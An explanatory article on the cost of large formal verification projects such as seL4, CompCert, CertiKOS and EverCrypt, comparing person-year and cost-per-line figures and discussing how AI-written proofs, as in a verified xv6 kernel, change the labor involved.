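# The labor cost of large formal verification projects and what AI has done to it

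## What a verification project produces and where the labor goes

Formal verification proves mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the software must do. A computer program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input and every path through the code, provided that the specification and the proof's assumptions are right. Testing gives weaker evidence because it checks only the inputs the tester chose.

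In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues list ten real systems that have been formally verified, including a C compiler (CompCert) that is now a commercial product and an operating system kernel (seL4) that has flown on an autonomous helicopter. They say the main obstacle to wider use is the amount of expert work required. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel, in 102 days with AI agents writing the proofs. Interpreting either figure requires knowing which work it counts, and that depends on what a verification project produces.

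### What people write, and what checks it

Besides the program, a project produces a specification, a set of invariants, a proof, and usually a library of general-purpose lemmas (small theorems that larger proofs reuse). An invariant is a condition that stays true while the program runs, for example on every pass through a loop or before and after every call into a kernel.

| Text | Who or what checks it |
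|---|---|
| Code | The proof tool, against the specification |
| Specification | People, against what they want the software to do |
| Invariants | The proof tool; a false invariant makes the proof fail |
| Proof | The proof tool, step by step |
| Libraries | The proof tool for the lemmas; people for any definition that the specification uses |

Specifications differ in strength. A safety property rules out a bad event, such as a crash or an out-of-bounds memory access. Functional correctness is stronger and requires every behavior of the code to be one the specification allows. Engineers who use SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language, grade their targets from bronze to platinum, which AdaCore reserves for full functional verification.

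The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean anything. It includes the proof checker, the specification, and a formal model of the machine that runs the code. For xv6, the machine model describes a computer built on RISC-V, an open processor design, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the existing processor model they had adopted. According to Klein and colleagues, the seL4 proofs rest on a hardware model that leaves out the caches and the boot process. A mistake in such a model can make a valid proof worthless, and the checker will not catch it.

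### One small function in two kinds of tool

Verification tools come in two main families. In a proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, a person or an AI writes the proof and a small trusted core checks it. A solver-based verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The programmer adds annotations to the code and writes a full proof only where the solver fails.

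Insertion sort on a list shows the difference. The algorithm needs two short functions:

```
insert(x, list):
  if list is empty, return [x]
  if x <= first(list), return x followed by list
  otherwise return first(list) followed by insert(x, rest(list))

sort(list):
  if list is empty, return []
  otherwise return insert(first(list), sort(rest(list)))
```

Frade (2025), in *Insertion Sort*, takes students through the Rocq version. She defines what it means for a list to be in order, and defines one list as a permutation of another if every integer occurs the same number of times in both. The theorem is that the output of the sort is in order and is a permutation of the input. The proof is by induction on the list. The empty list is trivial. For a list with first element *a* and remainder *l*, the prover may assume that sort(*l*) is correct, and must show that insert(*a*, sort(*l*)) is correct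 too. Frade's first attempt stops here because she has not yet proved anything about how insert behaves.

She therefore states two lemmas: inserting into an ordered list leaves it in order, and inserting *x* yields a permutation of *x* together with the old list. To help prove the permutation lemma, she adds three lemmas about counting occurrences and five general facts about permutations. Showing that no element gets lost or duplicated therefore takes much more work than showing that the output is in order.

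Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (lists)* verifies the same algorithm in Why3, a solver-based tool, with seven lines of annotation and no proof steps. Two of the lines on insert state that the result is sorted and that it is a permutation of *x* and the old list, which are exactly Frade's two lemmas. The solver filled in the steps from the lemmas to the conclusion, but Filliâtre still had to write down the facts the proof depends on.

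The boundary between the families is not sharp. Nipkow's *Sorting* uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove in one line that insertion adds exactly one element, by induction on the list followed by a call to the automatic prover. The proof is this short partly because it uses an imported library of multisets (collections that record how many times each element occurs), whereas Frade's students build their own theory of counting. Some of what looks like proof effort in one project is, in another, work that someone else already did in writing a library.

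### The same code under stronger specifications

In his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Gernot Heiser, one of the researchers behind seL4, uses sorting to show how much depends on the specification. He starts with a function that takes and returns a list of integers, then adds conditions one at a time. For each specification, the table shows a wrong answer it still allows for the input [1, 0, 1].

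| Conditions so far | Wrong answer that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output has the same length as the input | [1, 0, 1] |
| ... and is in order | [0, 1, 2] |
| ... and each of its elements comes from the input | [0, 0, 1] |
| ... and each value occurs as often as in the input | none |

A proof against any of the weaker specifications would be valid. In a Princeton course, students write a "sort" that fills the array with zeros and prove in Dafny that it meets a specification that requires only that the output be in order.

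The code of a correct sort is the same on every row. Heiser argues that the proof grows from row to row, and that the last condition takes much more work than the others. He does not measure this, but a Dafny tutorial (2023) comes close, using selection sort on an array. Selection sort uses one loop inside another to repeatedly find the smallest remaining value and swap it into place. Solvers handle loops poorly, so the programmer supplies invariants, which must be true when the loop starts and after every pass. Together, the invariants must imply the desired result when the loop ends.

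The tutorial needs one invariant to show that the program has no runtime errors. It states that the position of the smallest value found so far lies inside the array. To prove that the output is in order, the tutorial adds a second invariant, that the part of the array already processed is in order. The solver doesn't need this one, but the tutorial keeps it as documentation and as help for the verifier. Proving that the output holds the same values as the input takes two more, for a total of four. One of the two new invariants states that the recorded smallest value is the value at the recorded position, which any programmer would take for granted. The executable code has not changed up to this point.

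The tutorial then bounds the running time by proving that sorting *n* elements takes at most *n*² comparisons. Proving this takes seven invariants and four extra assertions, which are intermediate facts the programmer states as hints to the solver. The comparisons now go through a small method that counts them, and the compiler removes the counter. Even this version does not prove that the sort is stable (that equal elements keep their original order), which users may care about.

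Selection sort is a toy example, and the counts would differ with another solver or algorithm. Frade's list of lemmas, written in a different tool, also grows in the same place.

### Why people read the statement and not the proof

A small program checks every step of a machine-checked proof and rejects any step that does not follow, so no one needs to read the proof, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Someone still has to read the statement being proved, because the checker establishes only that the statement follows from the definitions, not that it matches what its author meant.

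This division matters a great deal once AI writes the proofs. According to MIT lecture notes, a small, independent checker allows the search for a proof to be as complex and unreliable as one likes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on this for xv6 and did not inspect the agents' proofs, because Rocq had checked them. They still had to vouch for the theorem themselves. The theorem lists the console output that the system may produce when a user types certain commands, and a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it. A reader can see this gap in the theorem's statement but not in the proof. The two researchers closed it with an ordinary test, running the kernel in an emulator and checking that it printed output.

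The claim that a checker accepted a proof also needs some care. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, as proofs that may exploit bugs or mislead the user. Lean marks a theorem as proved even if a lemma it depends on contains a placeholder in place of a proof. The manual therefore recommends printing the axioms behind the theorem, which exposes placeholders and any assumptions the author added. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in isolation, replays it through one or more checkers, and compares the theorem with a copy that a trusted person wrote beforehand. The manual still lists human error in that copy as a risk.

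Solver-based verifiers such as Dafny give somewhat less protection here, because the user normally trusts the solver's result without having a small checker examine a separate proof.

### The kinds of labor and the units for measuring them

The literature on cost often uses two units, the person-year and the proof-to-code ratio. A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, and it means little without a list of the activities it covers. The proof-to-code ratio is the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of verified code. Heiser calls it meaningless, and the sorting example shows why, since the ratio rises with every condition the programmer adds even though the code stays the same. Lines of proof are also no longer a reliable measure of hours of work. Two researchers using agents produced the xv6 proof in just over three months, and it has about 1.6 million lines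 for 6,657 lines of kernel code, a ratio of roughly 240 to 1.

The labor divides more usefully by activity, starting with specification. This includes modeling the machine, stating what the software must do, and checking that the specification is the intended one. Klein and colleagues note that a proof of functional correctness does not establish that last point. For seL4, the team went on to prove security properties of the specification, such as that no component can change data without authorization.

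Finding invariants is often the hard intellectual part, and Klein and colleagues observe that even fully automated provers need people to supply them. The difficulty does not follow the size of the code. Filliâtre reports in *Insertion sort (arrays)* that insertion sort is harder to verify on arrays than faster algorithms are, because the inner loop shifts elements while the program holds one value aside. The array is therefore not a permutation of the input in the middle of the loop, and his invariant has to describe the array that would result if the program put the missing value back.

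Once the specification and invariants are in place, writing the proof means filling in the steps. Much of the time goes into dealing with failures. When a verifier rejects something, the code or the invariant may be wrong, or the solver may only need a hint. In the Dafny tutorial, the solver failed to infer that comparing two numbers leaves the array unchanged. The fix was to assert the invariant after each statement in turn to find where the proof failed, then assert there that the array's contents were the same as before the comparison. This is the work that AI agents and better solvers could most directly take over.

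Work on tools and libraries belongs in a separate category because other projects can reuse them. The usual figure of 20 person-years for seL4 includes this work; Heiser puts the proof of the kernel itself at 11 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's 102 days also include building their framework from scratch, so a second kernel on the same framework ought to take less work.

The last activity is repair. A change to the code or the specification can break the proof. Repair starts long before the first release, because a proof attempt may expose a flaw in the requirements and send the team back to them, as Klein and colleagues describe. It continues for as long as anyone maintains the software. Some changes take little work. The Dafny tutorial shows how a programmer can keep the old, trusted version of a piece of code as the specification for the optimized one, and prove that the two agree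 without writing a new specification. Changes that add features need new specifications, invariants and proofs.

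## What seL4 cost, item by item

Published figures for the effort behind seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years, and its developers have estimated its cost at under $350 to $700 per line of code. The figures differ mainly because they count different things. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest breakdown. In 2015 Toby Murray, a co-author, told readers of the seL4 mailing list to treat it as the authoritative source on cost.

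### The kernel and the chain of proofs

A kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware offers no protection against its bugs. A microkernel such as seL4 minimizes privileged code by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. In July 2009, when the team finished its first full proof, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. It left out the assembly and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.

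The code is short but hard to split into separate parts. Heiser describes a microkernel as what remains after removing all the easy parts, and says almost everything in seL4 connects to everything else.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel in the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification states what each operation does from a user's point of view. The executable specification adds data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, together with a formal account of what C programs mean. The scheduler, for example, decides which thread (running program) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification it may pick any thread that is ready to run. In the executable specification it searches queues in order of priority, and the C code does the same with pointers and linked lists.

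A refinement proof shows that the more detailed description never does anything the more abstract one rules out. The team defined which states of the two descriptions correspond, then showed for each kernel operation that, starting from corresponding states, every result of the detailed version corresponds to a result the abstract version allows. One such proof, the design proof, links the abstract specification to the executable one, and another, the code proof, links the executable specification to the C code. Together they prove that the C code does only what the abstract specification permits.

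The kernel's designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and ran test programs against it on a hardware simulator. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle to produce the executable specification. Programmers rewrote the prototype in C by hand to make it fast.

### Where the person-years went

Klein and colleagues list these items for the work up to 2009:

| Item | Person-years |
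|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 |
| C implementation | 0.2 |
| Proof frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 0.2 |
| Design proof | 8 |
| Code proof | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The main project ran from April 2005 to July 2009, so the total labor amounts to about five people working full time for a little over four years.

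The team spent four-fifths of the design proof effort on invariants and one-fifth on showing that the two specifications correspond. The invariants took roughly 6.4 person-years, more than the code proof and writing the kernel combined. *seL4*, an earlier article on the project by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, counts about 75 invariants on the abstract specification, about 80 on the executable one, and none on the C code.

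The hardest invariants were specific to how seL4 works, such as those needed for memory reuse. The kernel can reuse a block of memory only if nothing else in the system still refers to it. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel makes one pointer comparison in a record of which access rights derive from which. To show that this check is enough, the team had to prove that every object in use has an access right pointing to it, and that those rights are in the proper place in the record. They also had to prove that whenever one object refers to another, the kernel can get back from the second to the first. They then had to prove that every other kernel operation, even one that deletes nothing, preserves each of these facts.

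In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a secure version of Unix. They finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the implementation proofs in five person-years and concluded that invariants dominated the work, as they did for seL4.

The abstract specification is listed at four person-months, under 2% of the total. It actually took more work, because the design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed errors in the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. The hours spent finding those errors appear in the table as proof effort.

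The code proof found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had already found. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places where someone had changed one part of the code and forgotten to change another. None was a flaw in an algorithm, since the design proof had already dealt with those. Many of the defects could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

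Klein and colleagues call all the figures in the table rough, conservative estimates. They went back and counted every contributor's effort week by week only for some of the later proofs. The breakdown is good enough to show that tools and invariants were the largest items, but the decimal places mean little.

### What each total counts

The figure of 20 person-years covers everything in the table except the development of the kernel itself, and those items add up to 20.5. Without the frameworks and the two specifications, the total is 11 person-years, for the design proof and the code proof.

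Two sources give a figure of 25 person-years but describe it differently. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010), gives it as the effort for verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. Trustworthy Systems gives it as the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification. The itemized figures fit the wider description better, since verification took 20.5 person-years and writing the kernel took 2.2. The remaining 2.3 would be about right for exploratory work and discarded models, which the 2014 table does not list. Klein also puts the kernel proof at about 12 person-years, where the 2014 paper has 11. Adding the half a person-year for the two specifications gives 11.5, which may explain the difference.

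Sources also disagree on the size of the proof. The usual figure is 200,000 lines, and Trustworthy Systems calls all of them manually written. Heiser objects that this count includes proofs that a tool generated. He puts the handwritten part at 165,000 lines, the sum of the design proof (110,000) and the code proof (55,000). The other 35,000 lines are frameworks and libraries as well as generated proofs, so the handwritten total is probably above 165,000. But 165,000 is the right number to compare with the 11 person-years, because the two cover the same work.

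The table below divides the 7,500 verified lines of C, and the lines of proof, by each effort total. The proof count is 200,000 lines where the total includes frameworks and 165,000 where it does not.

| What the effort covers | Person-years | Lines of C per person-year | Lines of proof per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project with exploratory work | 25 | 300 | 8,000 |
| Kernel, frameworks, specifications and proofs | 22.7 | 330 | 8,800 |
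| Frameworks, specifications and proofs | 20.5 | 370 | 9,800 |
| Design proof and code proof only | 11 | 680 | 15,000 |

So the same finished proof can be reported as 300 lines of code per person-year or nearly 700. Mismatched size and effort figures widen the range. Dividing 165,000 lines by 25 person-years gives 6,600 lines of proof per person-year, and dividing 200,000 by 11 gives 18,200. Using the proof's size from a later year distorts the rate further. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, because the team had added new theorems and updated the old ones as the kernel changed. Dividing that total by the original 20.5 person-years would give 23,000 lines per person-year, more than twice the real rate.

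The pace also varied within the project. The design proof went at about 13,800 lines per person-year and the code proof at about 18,300. The team had to discover nearly all of the invariants during the design proof.

Which row to use depends on the comparison. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's 102 days for xv6 include building a framework, so they should be compared with seL4's 20.5 person-years, not 11. That comparison still doesn't account for the differences between the two kernels.

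### The estimate for a second kernel

Klein and colleagues expected that verifying a new kernel by the same method would take 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel. In 2010 Klein estimated 10 person-years, "maybe 8", for a similar code base and the same team. Trustworthy Systems says under 10.

These estimates exclude the 9 person-years spent on frameworks because the frameworks now exist. That is reasonable as long as the new kernel uses the same subset of C and runs on one processor, as the verified seL4 does. The estimates also reduce the kernel proof from 11 person-years to 6, based on the team's judgment of how much it had learned, but a different team would start without that experience.

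In a 2016 blog post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser reports that verifying two operations of a file system called BilbyFS took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The developers wrote BilbyFS in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct, so they didn't have to write that proof by hand. But the two operations total only 500 lines, and a file system is easier to divide into independent parts than a microkernel is. Heiser warned against reading much into the numbers, since effort grows faster than code size.

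By 2025 he sounded less hopeful about kernels. He argued that nobody can really break seL4 into modules, and he did not expect anyone to verify a comparable kernel with significantly less effort soon. This is hard to reconcile with a repeat taking 6 person-years, unless he meant a team without seL4's tools and experience. He wrote it before the xv6 result.

### Dollars per line

Converting person-years into money adds another assumption, the price of a person-year. The published prices per line are below, with the effort behind each.

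| Source | Person-years counted | Price per line of code | Price per line for each person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein (2010), whole project | 25 | $700 | $28 |
| Klein (2010), kernel verification | 12 | under $350 | about $29 |
| Klein and colleagues (2014), kernel, frameworks and proof | 22.7 | $362 | $16 |
| Klein and colleagues (2014), estimated repeat | 8 | $127 | $16 |

The last column is the third divided by the second. If the team used 8,700 lines for both, a person-year cost about $244,000 in the 2010 calculation and $139,000 in the 2014 one. Most of the fall from $700 to $362 per line therefore comes from the lower assumed cost of a person-year. The effort shrank by only a tenth, from 25 to 22.7 person-years.

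Klein's "under $350" and the later $362 are also close only by coincidence. The $350 covers 12 person-years at a higher rate and excludes the frameworks, while the $362 covers 22.7 person-years at a lower rate and includes them. Heiser's 2016 post confuses the two. It refers to the 2014 paper but gives the cost as less than $400 per line, "not counting one-off investments into tools and proof libraries", which the paper's $362 includes. Without the 9 person-years spent on frameworks, the paper's figure would be about $220 at the same price per person-year.

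The team liked to compare these prices with certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. Its levels run up to EAL7, and the rule of thumb for EAL6 is $1,000 per line. For a program the size of seL4 that comes to $8.7 million, against about $3.1 million at $362 a line, or $6.1 million at $700. (The team's 2009 paper had $10,000 a line, which the 2014 paper corrects as an "embarrassing typo". Anyone who quotes the old figure makes seL4 look ten times better.)

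On these numbers verification is cheaper whichever price one uses, and it gives more assurance in one respect, since even EAL7 does not require a formal link between the design and the code. The comparison is loose, though, because, as Klein concedes, the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties, not functional correctness, and verification is only one part of certification. Heiser traces a figure of about $1,000 a line to Green Hills, which sells a certified kernel, and says it was the company's own estimate of the full cost, including design, testing, outside evaluation and certification. A vendor selling seL4 into the same market would also have to pay for evaluation, so the advantage is smaller than a ratio of $1,000 to $362 suggests, though Klein is probably right that proof is the most expensive part.

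### Verified against ordinary engineering

The other comparison is with an unverified kernel built to normal standards, and the team has published three different factors for it. In 2014 Klein and colleagues put the cost of verified software at about twice that of ordinary software. In a 2016 post, Heiser gave a factor of two to three over Pistachio, an earlier microkernel from a group in Karlsruhe. In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that verification was about five times as expensive as good traditional engineering, citing the 2014 paper.

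All three ratios come from the same data but divide different efforts. The effort of building an ordinary kernel can be taken as either 4 person-years, which SLOCCount (a tool that estimates effort from lines of code) gives for a program of seL4's size, or 6 person-years, which the Karlsruhe group reported for Pistachio.

| Effort for seL4 | Over the 4 person-year formula | Over Pistachio's 6 |
|---|---|---|
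| Everything, 22.7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Without frameworks, 13.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Estimated repeat, 8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The factor of two is the effort of the hypothetical repeat divided by the formula's estimate. Heiser's two to three is the actual effort without frameworks divided by the effort for Pistachio, which fits his remark about leaving out one-off investments. The factor of five is closest to the 20.5 person-years of verification divided by the formula's estimate, which gives 5.1. It is the only one of the three that includes the work of building the team's tools, so it best describes the effort a first project takes.

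Neither denominator measures the labor of building seL4 without verification. The formula's only adjustment for kernels is a setting for embedded software. Pistachio's developers had already built a predecessor called Hazelnut, and Heiser notes that they experimented less with the design than seL4's did. He adds that Pistachio's 6 person-years leave out years of bug-hunting after release, which seL4's verified code largely avoids. Dividing instead by the 2.2 person-years that seL4's own design and code took would give a ratio of 10. But that code still had 144 defects, which an unverified project would have had to find some other way or leave in place.

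A fourth factor, 25, came from outside the team, in a 2012 article. It claimed that NICTA, the Australian institute where the team worked, had shown verified development to cost 25 times as much as development with no verification, testing or quality assurance. Murray guessed that the writer had started from the total of 25 person-years, and recalled a remark by the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum that a small kernel takes about one person-year to write. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 25, but Murray considered the ratio meaningless because the kernel written in one person-year would be rubbish.

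### What the later proofs added

From 2009 to 2014 the team extended the chain of proofs in both directions, which took about 8.5 person-years on top of the earlier 22.7. The security proofs took 4.1 of those 8.5 person-years, or $78 per line.

The functional correctness proof greatly reduced the work needed to prove security properties. A property such as integrity, which says that no program can change data without permission, carries over automatically from the abstract specification to the C code. The team therefore only had to prove integrity on the abstract specification, which took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof on the C code would have taken about ten times as long, although nobody has tried it.

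Confidentiality, the property that no program can learn another's data without permission, took 40.7 person-months. It does not carry over as easily from the abstract specification to the code, because the specification leaves choices open. If it lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, it also permits a scheduler whose choice depends on a secret, and another program might then work out the secret from what it observes. The team had to remove such choices from the specification and update the existing correctness proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months, almost half the total. Changing the scheduler itself took another 1.8, and the confidentiality proofs took 20.4.

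The team also spent about 2 person-years on capDL, a language for describing which component of a system holds which access rights, and on proving that its model of the kernel agrees with the abstract specification. One experienced engineer, working part time over seven months, spent 5 person-months verifying the "fastpath", a hand-optimized route for messages between programs. The proof exposed a few defects in rare cases. Fixing them increased the time to send a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and later optimization reduced it to 227.

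The last extension, from the C code down to the machine code, took two people roughly 2 person-years. A tool translates each compiled function and its C original into a common form, and automatic solvers try to prove that the two agree. The solvers could use invariants that the earlier proofs had already established, which is partly why this step took so much less labor than the 11-person-year proof above it. With the compiler's optimization turned down a level, the method covered every function in the original proof except low-level hardware routines, which the team had assumed correct from the start. At the level normally used to build the kernel, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. The lower level typically makes system calls 15% to 25% slower, but users who accept that no longer have to trust the compiler. They do have to trust the translation tool and the solvers.

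## What CompCert and industrial projects cost

The seL4 team removed the compiler from its trusted base by checking the machine code of one kernel. Xavier Leroy, a researcher at the French institute Inria, verified a compiler instead, so that the guarantee would cover every program it compiles. His compiler, CompCert, translates a large subset of C into assembly code. Leroy published its size and the effort it took at several points between 2006 and 2014, which shows roughly what each extra person-year added.

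### CompCert, stage by stage

A compiler is easier to specify than a kernel. If compilation succeeds, the compiled program must do what the source program does, meaning it makes the same system calls with the same data and terminates only if the source program would. The guarantee does not apply if the source program does something C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. To make this precise, Leroy wrote a semantics (a formal definition of what programs mean) for C and another for assembly language.

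CompCert compiles C to assembly in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages. For each pass, Leroy proved that every step of the program before the pass matches a sequence of steps in the program after it, with the same input and output. He could prove the passes correct one at a time because the whole chain preserves behavior if each pass does.

The hard part of each proof is defining which states of the two programs match. Register allocation, for example, fits any number of variables into the processor's few registers and puts the overflow in memory. Two variables can share a register at different times, so a variable does not always equal the contents of its register. Leroy's definition therefore requires equality only for variables that the program may still read before it overwrites them.

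Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives 42,000 lines of Rocq and about 3 person-years for the first version of CompCert that compiled C to assembly. His *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and *Compiler verification for fun and profit* (2014) gives 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. The table adds two figures for the back end alone, the part that turns a simple intermediate language into assembly.

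| Year | Verified part | Lines of Rocq | Person-years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Back end, for programs that terminate | 35,000 | 1 |
| 2009 | Back end, for all programs | 37,000 | 2 |
| 2009 | Front and back end, from a subset of C to PowerPC | 42,000 | 3 |
| 2011 | The same, with one more verified pass at the front | 50,000 | 4 |
| 2014 | More of C; output for PowerPC, ARM and x86 | 100,000 | 6 |

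These totals cover writing the compiler as well as proving it correct. Although the numbers are rounded, the first two rows show why lines are a poor measure of work, since the effort doubled while the text grew by only about 2,000 lines. The 2006 theorem applied only to programs that terminate, a serious gap in a compiler for embedded control software, which is supposed to run forever. Leroy changed the style of semantics so that the theorem covered endless programs too. He could reuse large parts of the old proof because he had split it into separate lemmas, so the year's work added few lines.

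The last two person-years added 50,000 lines. The average was about 2,000 lines of compiler code per person-year by 2009 and about 2,500 by 2014.

The make-up of CompCert's source hardly changed as it grew. Compiler code made up 14% of the lines in 2009 and 15% in 2014, while the semantics fell from 10% to 8%. Lemmas, proof scripts and supporting material made up the rest, about three-quarters of the lines.

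The ratio of proof to code varied widely between compiler passes. In the 2009 back end, instruction selection has 838 lines of compiler code and about 1,150 lines of lemmas and proof scripts, or 1.4 lines for each line of code. Laying out the stack frame, the block of memory each function call uses, has 236 lines of code and 2,300 of lemmas and scripts, nearly 10 to 1. This step rearranges memory, so Leroy had to show that the areas of the frame never overlap, although compiler textbooks treat the step as obvious. During the proof he also found, unexpectedly, that a frame must be smaller than 2³² bytes, and CompCert now rejects any function that breaks this condition.

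Moving the back end to a second processor took much less work than building it for the first. Leroy ported it and its proof from PowerPC to ARM in about three weeks and changed less than 15% of the development, though the changes were more scattered than he would have liked.

### What the CompCert proof leaves out

In 2009 CompCert's proof started after parsing and stopped before assembling. An unverified parser, type checker and simplifier turned C files into the form the proof covers, and the system's assembler and linker turned CompCert's output into an executable. Leroy thought a proof for the assembler and linker would be feasible, "if unexciting". A parser is harder to specify, because the only available account of what a program's text means is the meaning of the structure the parser builds from it. By 2011 he had verified one of the steps the simplifier used to perform.

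Users also have to trust Rocq, the Caml compiler, and the tool that translates CompCert from Rocq into Caml, an ordinary programming language. Leroy considers the semantics of C and of assembly the most delicate part, because an error there would mean the theorem describes the wrong language. They are also the easiest part to review. The C semantics takes 1,100 lines and the PowerPC semantics about 500, plus the definitions of memory and machine arithmetic that both use. Nobody needs to review the semantics of the intermediate languages, because they do not appear in the final theorem.

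Trusting the conversion tool saved labor. Leroy wrote the compiler as functions in Rocq and reasoned about them directly, so he didn't need a separate code proof like seL4's, which took 3 person-years. He could do this because he was writing a new compiler and could choose the language. On a small set of test programs in 2009, code compiled by CompCert ran 12% slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its second optimization level.

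Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and many other compilers on randomly generated C programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The development version of CompCert from early 2011 was the only compiler in which they found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Every other compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

### A multicore kernel, distributed systems and cryptography

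CertiKOS is a research kernel that its developers verified in Rocq. Its multicore version has 6,500 lines of C and x86 assembly and runs on several processors, whereas the seL4 proof covers a single processor. The developers report that the single-processor version took 2 person-years and the multicore extension about 2 more, split roughly equally between a framework for reasoning about concurrent code and new features. That makes about 4 person-years in total, although their account can also be read as a list of separate items adding up to 6.

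They divided the kernel into layers and verified each layer against the interface of the one below. They reused the layers that touch only private data from the single-processor kernel without changes. The proof also caught a bug that testing had missed, in a lock that gives each waiting processor a numbered ticket. Each processor waited while the number being served was less than its ticket. After about four billion tickets the count returns to zero, and the processor holding ticket zero would take the lock while another still held it.

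*IronFleet* (2015) is a method for verifying distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over a network. The researchers used it to build a library that keeps copies of a service in agreement and a key-value store, both written from scratch in Dafny. Developing the method and both systems took 3.7 person-years. That figure isn't broken down, so it can't be used to estimate the labor a third system would take. The proofs cover liveness (the system eventually makes progress) as well as safety, which the researchers claimed as a first for practical distributed systems. The proofs don't cover the client program, which is written in C#.

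Cryptographic code suits verification because published standards already supply much of the specification. In *HACL*, Bhargavan, Beurdouche and colleagues describe a library of encryption, authentication and signature routines written in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and compiled to readable C. They proved memory safety and functional correctness against short specifications taken from the standards. They also proved that the code follows standard precautions against attackers who learn secrets by timing it. They chose a limited set of modern algorithms because each one needs its own proof, and mixing in unverified routines could undo the guarantees of the verified ones.

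EverCrypt, a later library, has over 124,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, from which its tools generate 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly. It grew out of Project Everest, a collaboration between three Microsoft Research laboratories, Carnegie Mellon University and Inria. Many interns and PhD students did substantial work on it, so any person-year total would depend heavily on how one counted them.

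Researchers did the proofs in every one of these projects, and often they had also designed the method.

### Comparing the projects

The table puts these projects beside seL4. The figures for seL4's specification and proof come from Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. All sizes are in lines.

| System | Tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Person-years | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
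| seL4 (2009) | Isabelle | 7,500 (C) | 4,900 | 165,000 | 11 | C code does only what the specification allows |
| CompCert (2009) | Rocq | 5,900 (Rocq) | 4,200 | 32,000 | 3 | Compiled program behaves like its source |
| CompCert (2014) | Rocq | 15,000 (Rocq) | 8,000 | 77,000 | 6 | Same, for more of C and three processors |
| CertiKOS, multicore | Rocq | 6,500 (C and assembly) | 5,200 | 90,000 | about 4 | Kernel calls meet their specification on several processors |
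| IronFleet, two systems | Dafny | — | — | — | 3.7 | Safety and liveness |
| EverCrypt | F* | 43,000 (generated C and assembly) | 124,000, with source code and proof | — | — | Functional correctness |

Lines of code per person-year are not comparable across these projects, because the code column mixes languages of very different density. Leroy estimates that CompCert's 15,000 lines of Rocq are equivalent to about 60,000 lines of Java, so its rate is 2,500 lines per person-year counted in Rocq or 10,000 counted in Java. EverCrypt's 43,000 lines were generated by a tool rather than written by hand.

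The effort column covers different activities for different projects. CompCert's figure includes writing the compiler, and IronFleet's includes inventing the method. The 11 person-years for seL4 cover only the two kernel proofs. For CertiKOS, most or all of the proof lines belong to the multicore extension, and the effort spent on them may be closer to 2 person-years than 4.

Even the number of specification lines depends on who counted. Heiser gives CertiKOS 1,400, while its developers count 5,249. He may have counted only the top-level interface. By his figures, CertiKOS has 68 lines of proof per line of specification, twice seL4's 34, and he remarks on how large its proof is. By the developers' figures, the ratio is about 17, half of seL4's.

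The projects differ most in the properties they prove. A theorem about a compiler establishes only that compiling a program does not introduce errors; the program itself may still be wrong. A kernel proof has to describe what every system call should do. IronFleet proves a liveness result, and the seL4 row has no equivalent. The effort per line would differ between these projects even if the same people had used the same tool for all of them.

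### A median across projects

In an appendix to *lf-lean*, a 2026 post about AI-written proofs, Theorem Labs surveyed large verification projects published between 2008 and 2022 and found a median of about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. Only lines of the program are counted, but the effort includes writing the specification and proof as well as the code. The company used this median to estimate how much labor its own AI-assisted project would have taken without AI.

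The survey includes a project if it produced substantial machine-checked proofs in a tool such as Rocq, Isabelle, F* or Dafny, and if a paper, technical report or official documentation gives enough numbers. The effort must also have gone into verifying something identifiable, which excludes pure tool-building and theory. The survey counts versions of the same system separately when their developers reported them separately, so CompCert appears at least twice.

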